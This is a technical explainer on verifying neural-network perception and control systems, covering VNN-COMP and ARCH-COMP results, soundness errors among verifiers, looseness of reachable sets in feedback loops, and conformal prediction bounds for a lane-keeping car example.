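VNN-COMP tests verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the verifier must either prove the property or find a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks. The networks had between about 100 and 138 million parameters, and included fully connected and convolutional networks, small vision transformers and networks with weights of only +1 or −1. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. In 2025 it solved 2,575 of 2,699 (95%), but the organisers changed the set of benchmarks in between, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

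The overall share also hides large differences. In both years a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers supplied 1,080 of the instances, and in 2025 α,β-CROWN solved every one of them. Its results elsewhere were more varied:

| Benchmark | Year | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 2026 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 2025 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
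| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 2026 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 2025 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Networks trained for certified robustness | 2026 | not listed | 38 of 60 |

The number of parameters is a poor predictor of difficulty. Some of the VGG-16 instances change only one pixel, which leaves most neurons stable. The transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to relax than ReLU. Difficulty also depends on how the instances were selected. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude instances that plain CROWN could prove, and α,β-CROWN had failed to solve 18 of the 60 instances in the last row in an earlier run of 1,000 seconds per instance.

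ACAS Xu shows how much the methods have improved. Its properties originally took between seconds and days to check, and some checks never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of about two minutes per instance.

The same benchmark allows a rough comparison of methods. Of its 139 true properties, Agate, an early-stage tool that combines interval propagation with input splitting, proved 85. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 54. α,β-CROWN, which combines optimised relaxation with splitting, proved all 139. With only five inputs, splitting seems to have helped more than a better relaxation did. On a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, with two to six inputs, α,β-CROWN proved all six true properties, while Agate and SuperSimple proved none.

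An instance also counts as "solved" when a tool finds a counterexample, so a tool can score high without proving many properties. The competition's largest inputs, with 1.2 million values, come from an aerospace benchmark of six instances. In 2025 PyRAT and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all six, so none of those properties can be proved. The lane-keeping network from the first section takes 393,216 input values. Its images vary far more than those in a typical competition instance, which allows only small changes to one given image.

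### Wrong answers and planted counterexamples

The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another produces a valid counterexample, the organisers reject the proof. A false proof counts as correct if no other tool refutes it, so there may be more errors than were recorded.

In 2026, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer. Agate gave 955, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10, SobolBox 2, and CORA and α,β-CROWN 1 each. These counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples, but only the false proofs are failures of soundness. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

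Some entries are unsound by design. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and reports a proof if they look safe, a method its developer describes as unsound. NNV combines sound methods with conformal prediction, which scales to larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee. On CIFAR-100 in 2025, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 of NNV's claims conflict with a counterexample. Conformal prediction is a plausible explanation, but the results don't show which method produced which claim.

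The scoring rule determined whether those 19 counted as errors. Because of rounding, a counterexample could violate a property on one machine and not on another, so the 2025 organisers scored the competition twice, once strictly and once allowing a discrepancy of one millionth. Across all tools, there were 62 wrong answers under the strict rule and 495 under the tolerant rule. SobolBox gave 437 of the 495, and α,β-CROWN gave none under either rule.

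SoundnessBench avoids some of this uncertainty because its designers know the answers. They train networks so that a violating input exists but standard search methods have trouble finding it. All 50 of the 2025 instances contained such a planted counterexample, so any claimed proof was suspect. The results were:

| Tool | Counterexamples found | Proofs claimed |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 |
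| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 |

All 30 claimed proofs earned points under the strict rule but drew penalties under the tolerant one. Since the verdict depends on a difference of one millionth, some of the planted counterexamples probably lie so close to the boundary that rounding determines whether they violate the property. The designers still consider a claimed proof a likely sign of a bug. They belong to the α,β-CROWN team, so that verifier's perfect score is less independent than the other scores.

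The 2026 rules try to separate the two problems. A counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of one ten-thousandth, the tool that found it still earns points, but the organisers don't use the counterexample to reject another tool's proof. This is fairer to tools with borderline proofs, but it makes the totals hard to compare between years. CORA had 20 wrong answers under the tolerant rule of 2025 and one in 2026, and the new rule may account for part of the drop.

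The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, is another reason to want independently checked proofs. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 instances in the main track with no recorded errors, but that record is evidence only for instances where another tool could have exposed a mistake. Ladner and colleagues list having every tool output proofs as a longer-term goal.

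### Linking the image to the scene

Most image instances in the competition concern robustness to small pixel changes. For the lane-keeping car, a robustness proof would bound how much the position estimate can change when the pixels of one photograph change slightly. It would not show that the estimate is correct, and it would not cover photographs taken elsewhere in the lane. To compare the estimate with the true offset, the verifier needs a formula that relates the scene to the image.

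Let G(x, w) be a model of the camera that turns a state x and conditions w, such as lighting, into an image. The claim to prove is then

|nn(G(x, w)) − g(x)| ≤ η  for every allowed x and w.

The image is now an intermediate result, and the verifier only has to cover the few numbers in x and w. G can come from geometry or from training.

### Explicit camera models

The simplest geometric model is the pinhole camera, which projects each point of the scene along a straight line through a single opening. Suppose that a lane marking lies 1.8 m to the right of the lane centre and 10 m ahead, and that the camera's focal length corresponds to 500 pixels. The marking then appears at the horizontal pixel position

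500 × (1.8 − x)/10 = 90 − 50x,

where x is the car's offset to the right. Moving the car by 2 cm shifts the marking by one pixel. This formula is easy to bound. The brightness of a pixel near the marking's edge is harder, because it can jump from asphalt to white paint within those 2 cm.

MetaRoom, one of the competition's benchmarks, applies a geometric model to indoor robots by projecting a dense cloud of points measured in a room into images from different camera positions. The networks have between 466,000 and 7.4 million parameters and sort the images into 20 kinds of object. The verifier has to determine whether the label stays the same when the camera turns slightly or moves slightly forwards or backwards. Of the 100 instances in 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 94 and found counterexamples to 5.

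However, the movements are extremely small, such as 0.01 mm in either direction or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A lane-keeping proof that used pieces of the same 0.02 mm width would need 90,000 of them to cover offsets from −0.9 m to 0.9 m, and more to cover changes in heading or lighting.

The ranges are probably so small partly because dependence between values is lost, as in the two-neuron example. An image has 5,376 values, all of which depend on a single number, the camera's displacement. But the designers compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and give the verifier only these limits. The resulting box also contains images in which one pixel comes from the camera's leftmost angle and its neighbour from the rightmost. The proof has to cover these images even though no camera could take them. Keeping the projection formula in symbolic form would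 avoid this, but the verifier would then have to handle a much more complicated function.

### Learned image generators

A learned generator, such as the one Akinwande and colleagues trained for the braking benchmark, combines with the network that processes its images to form a single larger network. The pixels become an intermediate layer, which preserves the dependence on the state.

The competition's LinearizeNN benchmark does this for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator and controller come from 2021 work by Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer. The combined network has 203,000 parameters but only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the environment. For each region of inputs, the verifier must show that the steering output stays within a margin of a simple linear formula.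 This bounds the component's error relative to that formula. In 2025, six of the seven tools settled all 60 instances, and the bound held in 59 of them.

Another benchmark, cGAN, comes closer to a perception error. Its generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers describing the environment, and produces an image of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from that image. The property to prove is that this estimate stays close to the input distance. In 2026 the two best tools proved 8 of the 21 instances and found counterexamples to 12. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, but each instance covers only small ranges of the five inputs.

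These counterexamples are useful because engineers can look at the generated image and try to reproduce the situation with a real camera. The proofs are harder to transfer, because the network that estimates the distance was also used to evaluate the generator's images during training. Good agreement between the two is therefore weak evidence about a separately trained network in a car.

### Images outside the model

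A proof about G covers only images that G can produce. Geng and colleagues object that physics-based models cannot capture the randomness of real sensing, for example when a laser pulse reflects off a surface in an unexpected direction. Generators can learn some of that randomness from data, but Geng and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generator is a valid substitute for the real environment. They add that pixel-level models are still difficult to verify at scale in a closed loop.

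For the bound to carry over to the road, every image that the real camera can take at state x would have to equal G(x, w) for some allowed w. Sensor noise alone rules out an exact match. A weaker condition would suffice if every real image lay within a distance δ of some generated one. With a Lipschitz constant L for the perception network, the error on real images would then be at most

η + L·δ.

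The extra term can easily be too large. If each of the lane-keeping camera's 393,216 values differs from the generated image by 1% of its range, the distance δ between the two images is about 6.3. Even if the position estimate could change by no more than 0.1 m per unit of distance, the extra term would add 0.63 m to a bound that has to stay below 0.9 m. A tighter analysis might use the fact that noise rarely pushes every pixel in the worst direction, but the resulting bound would then be probabilistic.

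The generator can also produce images that no real road would. The verifier has to cover these too, which makes η larger than necessary. Training on more photographs may reduce both problems. But δ is a bound over all images the camera could take, and engineers can measure it only on the images they have collected.

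## Conservatism, and how bounds grow inside the loop

Suppose engineers have proved a sound bound of η = 0.4 m on the position error in the lane-keeping example. The car starts within 0.2 m of the lane centre and has a margin of 0.9 m, so by the algebra in the first section it stays in its lane. A sound verifier can still fail to prove this, because each pass around the loop may enlarge the computed set of states more than necessary, and the next pass starts from the enlarged set.

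### Two meanings of "conservative"

Researchers use "conservative" as praise for a method that errs on the safe side, as in the earlier sections, and as a complaint about a result that is loose. Xie and Alanwar (2026) use the second sense in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, where they measure "conservatism" by the volume of the computed reachable sets.

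The 2.9 m bound that clipping gives for the lane camera is conservative in both senses.

### Measuring looseness

The most direct measure of conservatism is the width of the computed set divided by the width of the true one. Since the true set is usually unknown, researchers simulate many runs and use the spread of the simulated states instead. Simulations can miss extreme states, so this comparison tends to make a bound look looser than it is.

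Volume ratios need more careful interpretation because they depend on the number of state variables. A set that is 10% too wide in each of 12 directions has about 3.1 times the true volume (1.1^12).

Another measure of conservatism is the share of safe systems that a method fails to prove safe. Xie and Alanwar compared three ways of approximating a system's functions on six test cases that appeared safe in 50,000 simulated runs. Interval arithmetic proved none of the six safe, a method based on Taylor polynomials proved three, and their own method, based on Chebyshev polynomials, proved five. They sized some of the cases to fall between the limits of the two polynomial methods, so these results are not general success rates.

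In operation, a loose bound reduces performance. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide has to pass through a 2.4 m gap between a parked lorry and a wall, which leaves 0.3 m to spare on each side. If the position error never exceeds 0.25 m, the car stays within 0.25 m of the gap's centre line and can drive through. But if the engineers can only prove a bound of 0.4 m, a controller that respects the bound has to stop.

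### A false alarm on the second step

The plant equation in the lane example is x' = x − 0.5y, where y is the network's estimate of the offset x. One way to analyse the loop is to bound the software and the plant separately. If |x| ≤ r, the estimate satisfies |y| ≤ r + 0.4. The verifier then inserts this range into the plant equation as if y had nothing to do with x:

r' = r + 0.5(r + 0.4) = 1.5r + 0.2.

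The first section instead substituted y = x + v before computing any ranges, which gives

r' = 0.5r + 0.2.

Starting from 0.2 m, the two analyses produce these limits on the offset:

| Step | x and y treated as unrelated | Dependence kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |
| 2 | 0.95 m | 0.35 m |
| 3 | 1.625 m | 0.375 m |

If the analysis keeps the dependence, the limit on the car's offset approaches 0.4 m and never passes it. If the analysis drops the dependence, the computed set reaches 0.5 m on the first step and crosses the lane margin on the second, which is a false alarm. A car 0.2 m to the right of centre could reach 0.5 m on the first step only if its position were estimated as 0.6 m to the left, an error of 0.8 m, which is twice the proven error limit.

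Even a perfect network would not solve this, because with η = 0 the separate analysis gives r' = 1.5r, and r still exceeds 0.9 m on the fourth step.

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, explain that analysing the plant and the network separately effectively treats the controller as an adversary. The analysis lets the controller steer outwards from the edge, even though the real one steers towards the centre. They say that methods combining approximations of the plant and the network are more accurate, but often slow and hard to scale.

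Their own method is a compromise that uses linear bounds on the network and the derivatives of the plant equations, so that terms such as x − 0.5x combine before the verifier computes their ranges. It then treats the lower and upper limits of every state as the variables of one larger system, so it needs to simulate only one trajectory. They applied it to a platoon of vehicles with up to 200 state variables.

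General-purpose network verifiers can also keep this dependence. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) treats the plant and the controller as one computation and bounds the next state directly. Repeating the calculation gives a reachable set for each later step, but each repetition usually starts from a box or a similar simple shape.

### The wrapping effect

A box stores only a lower and an upper limit for each state. This loses nothing for the lane car, because its model has one state, but with two or more states the true set may not be a box.

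In suitable units, the position and velocity of a weight on a frictionless spring trace a circle. If both start anywhere between −1 and 1, the starting states form a square. After an eighth of a cycle, the square has turned by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around it has limits of ±1.41, and its corners contain states that the weight cannot reach.

If the verifier continues from this box, it must also track the unreachable corners. The box's limits grow to ±2 after the second step and ±16 after a full cycle, although the true set has by then returned to the original square. This growth, called the wrapping effect, occurs even when the bounds within each step are as tight as a box allows.

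Xie and Alanwar observed the same problem in a system whose damping changes smoothly between two levels. The simulated states stayed within a width of about 1 and eventually shrank towards a point, but the computed sets grew without limit once the box the method carried from step to step was about 1 wide.

A verifier can avoid intermediate boxes by analysing several steps together. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) calls this symbolic reachability, as opposed to concrete reachability, which computes a new set after every step. For the spring, an eight-step symbolic analysis would recover the limits of ±1.

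The drawback is that the problem grows with the number of steps. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the description of the exact reachable set grows in proportion to the total number of unstable neurons across all steps. With 20 unstable neurons per step, 50 steps would involve 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The method therefore lets the user limit the number of these decisions and replaces the rest with the triangle relaxation from the previous section.

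### Sets that keep track of dependence

Zonotopes, the linear expressions in shared symbols that the previous section used inside a network, can also track dependence between variables around the whole loop. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) gives a simple example of the benefit. If s is a symbol between −1 and 1, s − s is exactly 0, whereas subtracting the interval [−1, 1] from itself gives [−2, 2].

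In the lane example, let the starting offset be 0.2a and the first error 0.4b. Then

y = 0.2a + 0.4b,
x' = 0.2a − 0.5y = 0.1a − 0.2b.

The largest possible offset is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 m, as in the right-hand column of the table. If the next error is 0.4c, the following offset is 0.05a − 0.1b − 0.2c, which is at most 0.35 m. Zonotopes are also exact for the spring, because a rotated square is still a zonotope.

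Each step adds a symbol for the new error, so the expressions keep growing. Trapiello and colleagues limit their length by replacing the least important symbols with new independent ones, so that the resulting set still contains the original. This discards some dependence, and the user has to choose how much to discard for speed. Trapiello and colleagues also point out that passing sets between separate tools for the network and the plant usually loses the dependence at every handover, however accurate each tool is.

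Zonotopes have flat sides, so they fit curved sets poorly. For example, the points (s, s²) for s between −1 and 1 form a parabola, which a zonotope must enclose in a shape with area, such as a rectangle. A polynomial zonotope may contain powers and products of symbols, so it can represent the curve exactly. Xie and Alanwar note that no step needs an approximation if the plant and the controller contain only polynomials. The verifier may still have to shorten the expressions, however.

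A Taylor model represents a function that is not a polynomial, such as a sine or the smooth functions inside many networks, by a polynomial plus an interval that covers the remaining error. For sin(x), the polynomial x − x³/6 is wrong by at most 0.00026 when x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. When x lies between −2 and 2, the error bound for the same polynomial is 0.27, about a thousand times as large. Taylor models are therefore very accurate for small sets but can fail abruptly for large ones.

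A Taylor polynomial matches the function at one point, whereas a Chebyshev polynomial spreads its error over the whole interval. Xie and Alanwar compared the two on the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, with degree-10 polynomials. The Taylor bounds were about 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev bounds were 1.3 times as wide.

In closed loops, the advantage was much smaller. For three of the families of systems tested, Chebyshev polynomials allowed starting sets only 7–22% wider than Taylor polynomials did, because wrapping limited both methods. The gain still matters when a few per cent determine whether a proof succeeds.

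### Splitting the starting set

A verifier can also split a loop's set of starting states, just as it can split a network's inputs. The system is safe if it is safe starting from each piece. Smaller pieces reduce both the error of polynomial approximations and the extra conservatism from lost dependence between variables.

Splitting does not always remove the cause of the looseness. In the lane example, suppose the verifier treats x and y as unrelated but divides the starting offsets into arbitrarily small pieces. The limits are then 0.3 m, 0.55 m and 0.975 m, so the false alarm comes on the third step instead of the second. New perception error widens every piece again at each step, so the verifier would have to keep splitting.

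As with network inputs, the number of pieces multiplies with each additional state, so verifiers are designed to split only where it helps. Trapiello and colleagues choose where to split using the coefficient of each starting symbol, which indicates how strongly that direction affects the final set. Xie and Alanwar split only the widest direction, which takes less computation. In one test, their Taylor method needed three runs, including a failed one on the undivided set, to prove what their Chebyshev method proved in one.

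### The ARCH-COMP benchmarks

ARCH-COMP, the yearly exercise that includes the cruise-control benchmark, tests reachability tools on complete loops. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks using the same hardware:

- CORA represents the states with polynomial zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach combines linear relaxation of the network with Taylor models of the plant, and splits the starting set when necessary.
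- JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network.
- immrax uses intervals and other sets with flat sides, and builds on the work of Jafarpour and colleagues.

The controllers are small, each with at most five hidden layers, a thousand neurons, 12 inputs and 6 outputs. The quadrotor controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and the spacecraft-docking controller has two of 256.

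The 12 benchmarks contain 23 instances, of which 14 were proved by at least one tool, 7 were refuted by at least one tool, and 2 were left open. These counts exclude immrax's refutations, for a reason explained below. The table shows how many seconds each of the other tools needed for nine of the proofs, and what happened on the two open instances.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
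| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight (TORA), staying within limits | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 411.6 | 134.9 | not proved |
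| Robot navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | no result | unknown |
| Pole balanced on a cart | smaller starting set only | unknown | no result |

Two further proofs concern TORA with other controllers, and all three tools in the table completed them in less than 8 seconds.

The last three proofs cover only some of the pilot behavior that their specification allows. They come from a benchmark in which networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The specification requires safety for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the tools fixed a rule, either always taking the middle acceleration or always taking the one that brings the aircraft closer together. For a starting climb rate of −22.5, they proved safety under the middle rule and found a violation under the other, so the full specification is false in that case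 even though a proof was recorded.

Five of the seven refutations also come from this benchmark. The other two are for an airplane model and the double pendulum with its "more robust" controller, which has to meet tighter limits than the "less robust" one. One real violation is enough to refute a property. CORA first simulates random runs. If one of them violates the property, CORA computes a reachable set around that run to confirm that numerical error did not cause the violation.

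Sasaki and colleagues note that immrax analyses a different system from the one in the benchmarks, where a controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. immrax treats the command as changing continuously. On the single pendulum, it found a violation in this continuous version, while the other three tools proved the original version safe. These verdicts are compatible because they concern different models. On attitude control, the results table lists a refutation by immrax, but the accompanying text describes a proof, so that entry is hard to interpret.

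#### Where looseness decided the result

The navigation benchmark shows that the controller affects how hard the proof is. Both of its networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but the standard one was trained on single states and the robust one on sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for the standard network, and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard network and 25 for the robust one.

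On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting ranges a hundredth as wide in each of six states. CORA proved it for the full set in 33 seconds, so JuliaReach's "unknown" result came from its loose bounds, not from a fault in the controller.

The docking benchmark leaves very little room for loose bounds. The spacecraft's speed must stay below 0.2 m/s plus a term that grows with its distance from the target. At the worst corner of the starting set, the speed is 0.396 m/s and the limit is 0.403 m/s, a margin of less than 2%. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's nonlinear form, but the narrow margin probably contributes. JuliaReach succeeded with the permitted starting velocities halved, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198 m/s.

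For the pole on a cart, the number of steps is a likely cause. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the specification runs to 10 seconds, so there are 500 steps. If each step made the set 1% too wide, the final set would be about 145 times as wide as it should be, compared with 1.6 times after the 50 steps of the cruise-control benchmark. CORA proved the pole's specification only after every starting range was shrunk to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

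#### Little movement since 2025

The benchmarks and hardware were the same in 2025 as in 2026, so the results can be compared directly. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez et al., 2025) covers five tools, the four from 2026 and NNV. Together they also proved 14 instances, refuted 7 and left the same 2 open. The 2024 results were similar, and the only gain in 2025 was one more proof by CORA.

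Some tools became faster. JuliaReach's time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum and from 232 seconds to 66 on TORA, after its developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries. They did this partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code, so some of the improvement restored lost speed. The new version was slower than the old one on attitude control and robot navigation.

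The 2025 results also allow a comparison between splitting the starting set and keeping the dependence between the network and the plant. For one of the TORA controllers, NNV split the set into 768 pieces and took 64 seconds, while JuliaReach proved the same property in 0.4 seconds without splitting. The tools use different programming languages, which affects their speed, but Trapiello and colleagues name NNV among the tools that lose that dependence.

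### What an "unknown" verdict means

"Unknown" means the tool found neither a proof nor a violation. Its computed set may have overlapped the unsafe region, failed to fit inside the goal, or grown until the calculation broke down. Xie and Alanwar write that the verdict "carries no information" about whether the system is safe. On the double pendulum, for example, CORA returned "unknown" for a property that two other tools proved.

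The verdict doesn't give a probability either. An "unknown" result does not mean that the car is 50% safe. A small overlap between the computed set and the unsafe region does not imply a small risk, because the overlap may contain no reachable states or may contain a state that the car reaches on every drive.

No tool can eliminate the verdict altogether. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a system with a ReLU controller reaches a given set of states, even if the plant is trivial and the network has only three inputs and outputs. The proof constructs a loop that imitates a simple computer that may run forever. Over a fixed number of steps, the exact encodings of the previous section can decide reachability for a linear plant with a ReLU controller, though the computation may be too large to be practical.

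Engineers who get an "unknown" result have no proof of safety. They can try a tighter method, split the starting set or search for a violation. They can also retrain the controller or restrict where the system may start.

### Is worst-case analysis too loose to use?

Worst-case bounds become too loose to be useful in a feedback loop when the method discards dependence, as the lane example shows even for a perfect network. Some other sound methods keep the bounds tight enough to be useful. For each of the 14 properties proved in 2026, at least one tool finished in under two and a half minutes, and for 11 of them in under 10 seconds.

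Some of these proofs also have a large margin. Xie and Alanwar widened the starting set of one TORA benchmark until their calculations broke down. Their Taylor method worked up to 76 times the published width and their Chebyshev method up to 102 times. At the published width, the two methods' sets agreed to eight significant digits. Wrapping was therefore not the main obstacle on that benchmark. However, these calculations cover the states only at discrete steps of a numerical model, and completing one does not by itself prove the safety property.

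The objection is stronger for larger problems. The competition's controllers are much smaller than the image networks of the previous section, and some of its starting sets are small. The unicycle starts within a square 5 cm wide, so covering one square metre of starting positions would take 400 such squares. The developers also tuned their tools for individual benchmarks, and the reported times exclude that work. These limitations, together with two years of almost unchanged verdicts, suggest that the methods work well on small systems but have not yet been shown to scale to large ones.

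For a car that steers by camera, the size of η may be a bigger problem than growth inside the loop. The lane example tolerates any η below 0.9 m if the analysis keeps the dependence between x and y. The competition offers no evidence on whether engineers could prove such a bound, because its controllers receive the state directly and none of its benchmarks includes a camera.

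## Statistical guarantees and what their probabilities mean

Engineers who cannot prove a useful limit on a camera network's error can still measure the error on many drives and infer a limit. Suppose they record 999 drives with the lane-keeping car, compare the network's position estimate with an accurate reference at every step, and note the largest error of each drive. Conformal prediction uses these 999 errors to compute a limit η such that the largest error on the next drive is at most η with at least a chosen probability, here 95%.

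### The rank of a new score

Statisticians call the number that summarises each case its score. Here, a drive's score is its largest error, so a high score means a bad drive. The 999 recorded drives form the calibration set. Let R₀ be the score of the next drive.

The method assumes that the 1,000 scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Scores from independent drives under the same conditions are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, R₀ is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, which Geng and colleagues describe as its rank being uniformly distributed.

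Let R₍ₖ₎ be the kth smallest of n calibration scores. The new score is below R₍ₖ₎ exactly when it is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, so

P(R₀ ≤ R₍ₖ₎) = k/(n + 1).

This probability is at least 1 − α when k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Equal scores can only raise it. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, k is 950, so η is the 950th smallest score. Suppose that this score is 0.4 m and the other 49 calibration drives had larger errors.

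The "+ 1" accounts for the new drive. Without it, a 95% bound from 20 scores would be the 19th smallest score, whose coverage is only 19/21, or about 90.5%. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the correction as adding an infinite score to the calibration list. If k is larger than n, η is this infinite score and the bound is useless. At α = 0.05 this happens with fewer than 19 drives.

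For continuous scores, the coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), according to Lindemann and colleagues, so the guarantee is not loose in the way that reachable sets can be. In the lane example, the coverage is exactly 95%.

This derivation doesn't depend on how the network works. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the guarantee holds even if the model fits the data very badly and the sample is small. A bad network gets a large η. The size of the network doesn't matter either, since the only computation beyond running it is sorting the scores.

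The calibration drives must be separate from those used to train the network, because its errors are usually smaller on training images than on new ones. Engineers therefore split their data into a training part and a calibration part, which is why the method's full name is split conformal prediction.

Because 0.4 m is below 0.9 m, the algebra in the first section implies that the car stays in its lane throughout a new drive with probability at least 95%. This requires the plant model to be correct and the new drive to be exchangeable with the calibration drives. A change of camera or season could break that exchangeability.

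### Why each drive counts once

If every drive has 90 steps, the 999 drives contain 89,910 images. These images cannot be treated as separate calibration cases, because images from the same drive are not exchangeable with an image from a new drive. Low sun that spoils one image usually spoils the next one too, so similar errors occur in runs. Reordering the errors across drives would break up these runs and change the errors' joint probability.

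We could infer little about whole drives even from a correct limit for single images. If 5% of all images exceed the limit, those images could all come from 5% of the drives, or every drive could contain four or five of them.

Scoring each drive by its largest error avoids the problem. If the largest error is within η, so are the other 89, however strongly the errors depend on each other.

#### The cost of a union bound

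An alternative is to compute a separate limit for each step. The errors at step 40 of the 999 calibration drives are exchangeable with the error at step 40 of a new drive, so conformal prediction applies to that step alone. The same holds for the other 89 steps. The engineers then combine the results with a union bound, which uses the fact that the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the individual probabilities:

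P(a violation at any step) ≤ 90 × (0.05/90) = 0.05.

Each step therefore gets a miscoverage level of 0.05/90, or about 0.00056. With 999 drives, the limit at each step would have to be the 1,000th smallest of 999 errors, so it is infinite. The limits become finite at 1,799 drives, and even then each one is the largest error recorded at that step in any drive. With a single score per drive, the limit is finite from 19 drives.

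Longer drives require more calibration drives. At 30 images per second, 90 steps last three seconds. A one-minute drive has 1,800 steps and would need 35,999 calibration drives.

The union bound is valid for any dependence between steps, but it is tight only if failures at different steps never happen on the same drive. In a car, several steps of the same drive often fail, because whatever causes the network to fail tends to last for more than one image. Geng and colleagues write that the resulting bounds become too conservative for planning or safety-critical use as the number of steps grows.

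Using the largest error as the score also has a drawback, because the worst step of a drive sets the bound for every step. If errors are usually largest at the start, η is larger than necessary at later steps. Geng and colleagues describe earlier work that weights the errors differently at each step before taking the largest, which still gives one score per drive. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in conformal prediction, because a bad score gives an uninformative bound even though the coverage guarantee holds for any score.

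### Coverage for one calibration set

The 95% in the lane example is an average over both the calibration set and the new drive. If many teams each recorded 999 drives, computed their own η, and then made one more drive, on average 95% of those extra drives would stay within the limit. Statisticians call this marginal coverage.

In practice, a team has only one calibration set. Once it has computed η = 0.4 m, some fixed share p of future drives will stay within 0.4 m. The team doesn't know p, which need not be 95%. If the calibration drives happened to be easy, η is too small and p is below 95%.

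For independent drives with continuous scores, p follows a Beta(950, 50) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. This is because, for each calibration drive, the probability that a new drive scores lower is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and p is the 950th smallest of these 999 probabilities. In nearly half of all calibration sets, p is below 95%.

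The table shows how the spread depends on the number of drives. In each row, the marginal coverage is exactly 95%.

| Calibration drives | Rank used for η | Standard deviation of p | Value that p exceeds for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 4.8 points | 85.4% |
| 99 | 95 | 2.2 points | 91.0% |
| 999 | 950 | 0.7 points | 93.8% |
| 9,999 | 9,500 | 0.2 points | 94.6% |

Engineers can require p to be at least 95% for most calibration sets. No method can guarantee this with a finite η for every possible calibration set, because all 999 drives could be unusually easy. Lindemann and Deshmukh's slides *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, based on the survey of the same name, call the requirement calibration-conditional coverage and credit it to a 2012 paper by Vladimir Vovk. The only change to the method is a higher rank for η. To be 95% confident that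 p is at least 95%, engineers with 999 drives must use the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th, which leaves 38 drives above the limit instead of 49.

This stricter form seems better suited to a manufacturer that computes η once and relies on it for every car it sells. If the calibration set was unlucky, all the cars have the same shortfall, and later drives do not average it out.

### Coverage in a particular state

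Coverage also varies between kinds of drives. Suppose that 95% of drives take place in daylight and 5% at dusk, and that 99% of the daylight drives stay within η. Overall coverage is then 95% even if only 19% of the dusk drives stay within η (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.95), so the overall figure gives little assurance to a driver who commutes at dusk.

For a few broad groups, engineers can fix this by calibrating each group separately, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction. About 50 of the 999 drives would be at dusk, and the dusk limit would be the second largest error among them. But each group needs at least 19 drives for its limit to be finite. Four kinds each of lighting, weather and road make 64 groups, with fewer than 16 drives per group on average.

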